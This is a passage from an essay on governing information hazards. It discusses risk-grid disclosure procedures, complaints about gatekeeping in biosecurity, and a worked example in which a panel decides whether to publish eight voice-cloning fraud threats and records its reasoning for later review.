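A low-risk project goes ahead without restrictions. At intermediate risk, the team publishes its results without hazardous parts such as the method or sensitive data. At high risk, it shares the results only with selected people who need them, and at critical risk it does not do the research. A project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, for example, is intermediate risk.

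Atanda and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the grid. It can put likelihoods of 0.01% and 1% in the same row, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold for equally severe events. They recommend calculating expected harm directly for unlikely but severe disasters.

The procedure's great strength is that it makes the team think about disclosure before it has an exciting result to announce. It is weaker on benefits, because the scores measure only risk and the leaders decide how much the benefits count. It is also weaker on independence, because those leaders decide whether to call in the review board and can ignore its advice. The schedule includes no check after the project ends, so a ranking's holder would have to add review dates. The holder should also let people outside the organisation ask for a review.

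Atanda and colleagues recommend logging decisions and the reasons for them, and suggest publishing anonymised cases or statistics. An outsider could then see, for instance, that an institute had restricted forty findings and never released any of them.

### The complaint about gatekeepers

The usual advice for avoiding the unilateralist's curse is to consult someone senior. But if everyone consults the same few people, everyone who follows their advice will repeat their mistakes.

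*How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, posted online in 2023, makes this complaint about biosecurity work within effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Its author, who had a scholarship from the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that the funder's staff in effect controlled entry to the field. The staff were unusually cautious about hazardous information and too busy to explain their thinking, so newcomers could neither learn the staff's rules nor criticise them. Beginners instead gathered around a few approved projects, such as stockpiling protective equipment.

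The post uses the example of a respirator stockpile to show how this secrecy makes defenses harder to fund. High-grade respirators for 1% of the world's population, at $500 each, would cost $40 billion and last about five years. No finance ministry would spend that much without asking which pandemic would require them, and a detailed answer might be hazardous.

Several of the experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours had similar frustrations. One had struggled even to define the problem they were supposed to solve, because colleagues would not describe it. Another thought a few people had gained great influence by controlling sensitive information, and that their judgement, where the expert could check it, was not good enough to justify trusting them. These opinions are anonymous, and other interviewees disagreed. One wanted to disclose threats publicly only when there was no other way to reach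 the people who needed to know.

*Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, which Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote for newcomers to the field, gives the fullest reply. They concede that caution hampers coordination and original thinking, but point out that even if twenty-four people keep an idea to themselves, a twenty-fifth can release it irreversibly. They also doubt that newcomers need the details of new threats, because many of the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air, work against a wide range of diseases.

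Their numerical example is less persuasive. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over thirty years and that will become widely known in ten years if nobody reveals it sooner. Revealing it today lengthens the dangerous period by half, from twenty years to thirty, which they say could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. That figure is correct only if the design has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it makes up 5% of a total risk of 10%, revealing it adds 0.25 percentage points. The example also assumes that nobody uses the extra ten years to build a defence.

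Bakerlee and Alexanian are convincing about reading groups, where a beginner who invents a new threat can do little to stop it. Their argument is much weaker for people who already have a job to do, such as checking DNA orders. It is also no reason to keep the rules secret. Their guidance includes a public list of examples that are safe to discuss, which a newcomer can learn from or dispute without seeing anything dangerous. The 2023 post also proposes a hotline for people who are unsure, which would help as long as the same few people did not always answer it.

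### Eight threats from start to finish

Suppose the institute that studied voice cloning repeats its exercise and identifies eight threats. Before anyone scores them, it appoints a panel of five: a fraud investigator, a broadcast engineer, a statistician, a hospital security manager and a consumer advocate chosen by an outside group.

The panel first decides who can see each part of the ranking. It publishes the full method and groups the threats into bands instead of giving exact ranks. Reviewers and the organisations that must respond get the scores. Emergency planners get scenarios that describe the crisis but not how the attacker caused it. Any judgement that a particular defence is weak goes only to the organisation that can fix it, and the panel removes any sentence in the published reasons that reveals such a weakness.

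It then considers each threat.

| Threat | Would attackers learn much? | Exposure window | Who can act | Release | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls to bank helplines | No | 6 months | Banks | Public now; test results only to the banks concerned | 6 months |
| Fake calls to relatives | No | No clear end | Every family | Public now, with advice | 1 year |
| Fake emergency announcement | Yes | 9 months | Broadcasters | Broadcasters now; public once nine in ten pass a test, or after 2 years | 6 months |
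| Fake statement by a chief executive | No | Weeks | Companies and news agencies | Public now | 1 year |
| Fake recording of an election candidate | No | No clear end | Parties, journalists and voters | Public now | 3 months before the next election |
| Fake calls to hospital wards for patients' details | Disputed | 3 months | Hospitals | Hospitals now; public decision later | 3 months |
| Forged recording offered as court evidence | Very little | Several years | Courts and forensic laboratories | Public now | 2 years |
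| Copying a singer's voice without permission | No | Depends on new laws | Lawmakers and music services | Public now | 2 years |

A long exposure window is a reason to delay publication only if publishing would attract more attackers. Courts may need years to improve at detecting forged recordings, but litigants who would forge evidence have already heard of voice cloning, so delay would protect nobody. The fake emergency announcement has a much shorter window, but publishing it needs more care because some hoaxers may not have thought of it.

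The panel is split over the hospital calls, though all its members agree that requiring staff to ring callers back on a known number would halve the number of calls that succeed, and that hospitals could introduce this rule in three months. They also agree that private warnings would persuade only half the hospitals to adopt the rule, while publicity would persuade all of them.

The fraud investigator thinks that people who want patients' records already know this trick, and that publication would increase attempts by 10%. If so, harm would fall to 1.1 × 0.5, or 55% of its present level, once the rule is in place. Private warnings would reduce it only to 75%, so the investigator votes to publish. The hospital security manager expects publication to triple attempts. Harm would then rise to 3 × 0.5, or 150% of its present level, so the manager prefers private warnings.

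Both have done the sum correctly and disagree only about how many new attackers publicity would create. They will make different choices until they agree on whether the increase would be more or less than 50%. More argument about openness would not settle that, so the panel votes to warn hospitals privately for three months and to ask thirty of them to search their records for such calls. If many have already received them, the investigator is probably right that attackers know the method.

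The panel records its decision in a form that a stranger could check later:

- Decision: hospitals receive the entry now, and the panel votes on publication in three months.
- Vote: three to two, with the investigator's objection attached.
- Main assumption: publicity might increase attempts by more than half.
- Evidence that would change the decision: records showing that such calls are already common.
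- Person responsible for the review: the statistician.

If the statistician leaves the institute, a named successor must take over the review. The institute also publishes a hash commitment to the record, so that it cannot later replace its original reason for waiting with a better one.

### Signs of a wrong decision

A restriction has probably failed if defenders have to rebuild the withheld work, as the hackathon team tried to do for the Global Risk Index. If competent outsiders can reproduce a ranking in a weekend, many attackers could too, and the secrecy mostly hinders defenders. But the restriction may be stopping some attackers if outsiders try to reproduce the ranking and fail.

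The decision to restrict a finding is also suspect when the people who received it do nothing. The case for telling only hospitals is that they will change their procedures. If none has done so by the three-month review, more secrecy would not solve the problem, which may be that the panel sent the warning to the wrong department or that hospitals need public pressure before they spend money.

Secrecy can spread from dangerous facts to embarrassing ones. An expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours said people usually avoid accusing countries of having biological weapons programmes for diplomatic reasons, not because the information is hazardous. A grantmaker at Effective Giving, a group that advises donors, replied to the 2023 complaint by listing other obstacles to openness in the group's own work, including lack of time, relations with future donors and public image. These can be legitimate reasons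 to withhold information, but the holder should not describe them as security reasons. One test is whether the holder would still keep the information secret if it were flattering.

The clearest sign that publishing a ranking was a mistake is an attacker who cites it, as Zawahiri cited his enemy's warnings. Investigators could look for such references in seized computers, court records and fraudsters' online forums, though they will rarely find any. The ranking's holder can also compare attacks involving a published threat with those involving a similar unpublished one. Victims may report the published threat more often simply because they have learned to recognise it, so losses or confirmed cases are a better measure than complaints.

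None of these signs proves the decision was wrong. An attacker who quotes a ranking may have chosen the method before reading it, and hospitals may ignore a warning that was worth sending. Each sign should still lead to a review before the date in the record.

### What cannot be undone

When publishing and withholding information look equally good, the holder has a sound reason to wait, because it can usually publish later but cannot undo publication. This reason is stronger if the holder expects to learn something soon, as the panel does from the hospitals' records.

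Waiting also has irreversible effects, though, because lifting a restriction later doesn't restore the time people could have spent preparing. Suppose hoaxers would think of the fake emergency announcement on their own in a year, and broadcasters need nine months to secure their systems. If the institute warns broadcasters today, they will finish three months before the hoaxers think of it. If the institute spends six months deciding first, they will finish three months after.

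Some chances to act also disappear, such as the chance to redirect a young field like mirror life. People who lose their savings to a fraud that experts had already identified cannot undo that loss either.

A holder that wants more time should therefore say what it expects to learn and by when. If nothing it could learn would change its decision, it has no reason to wait.
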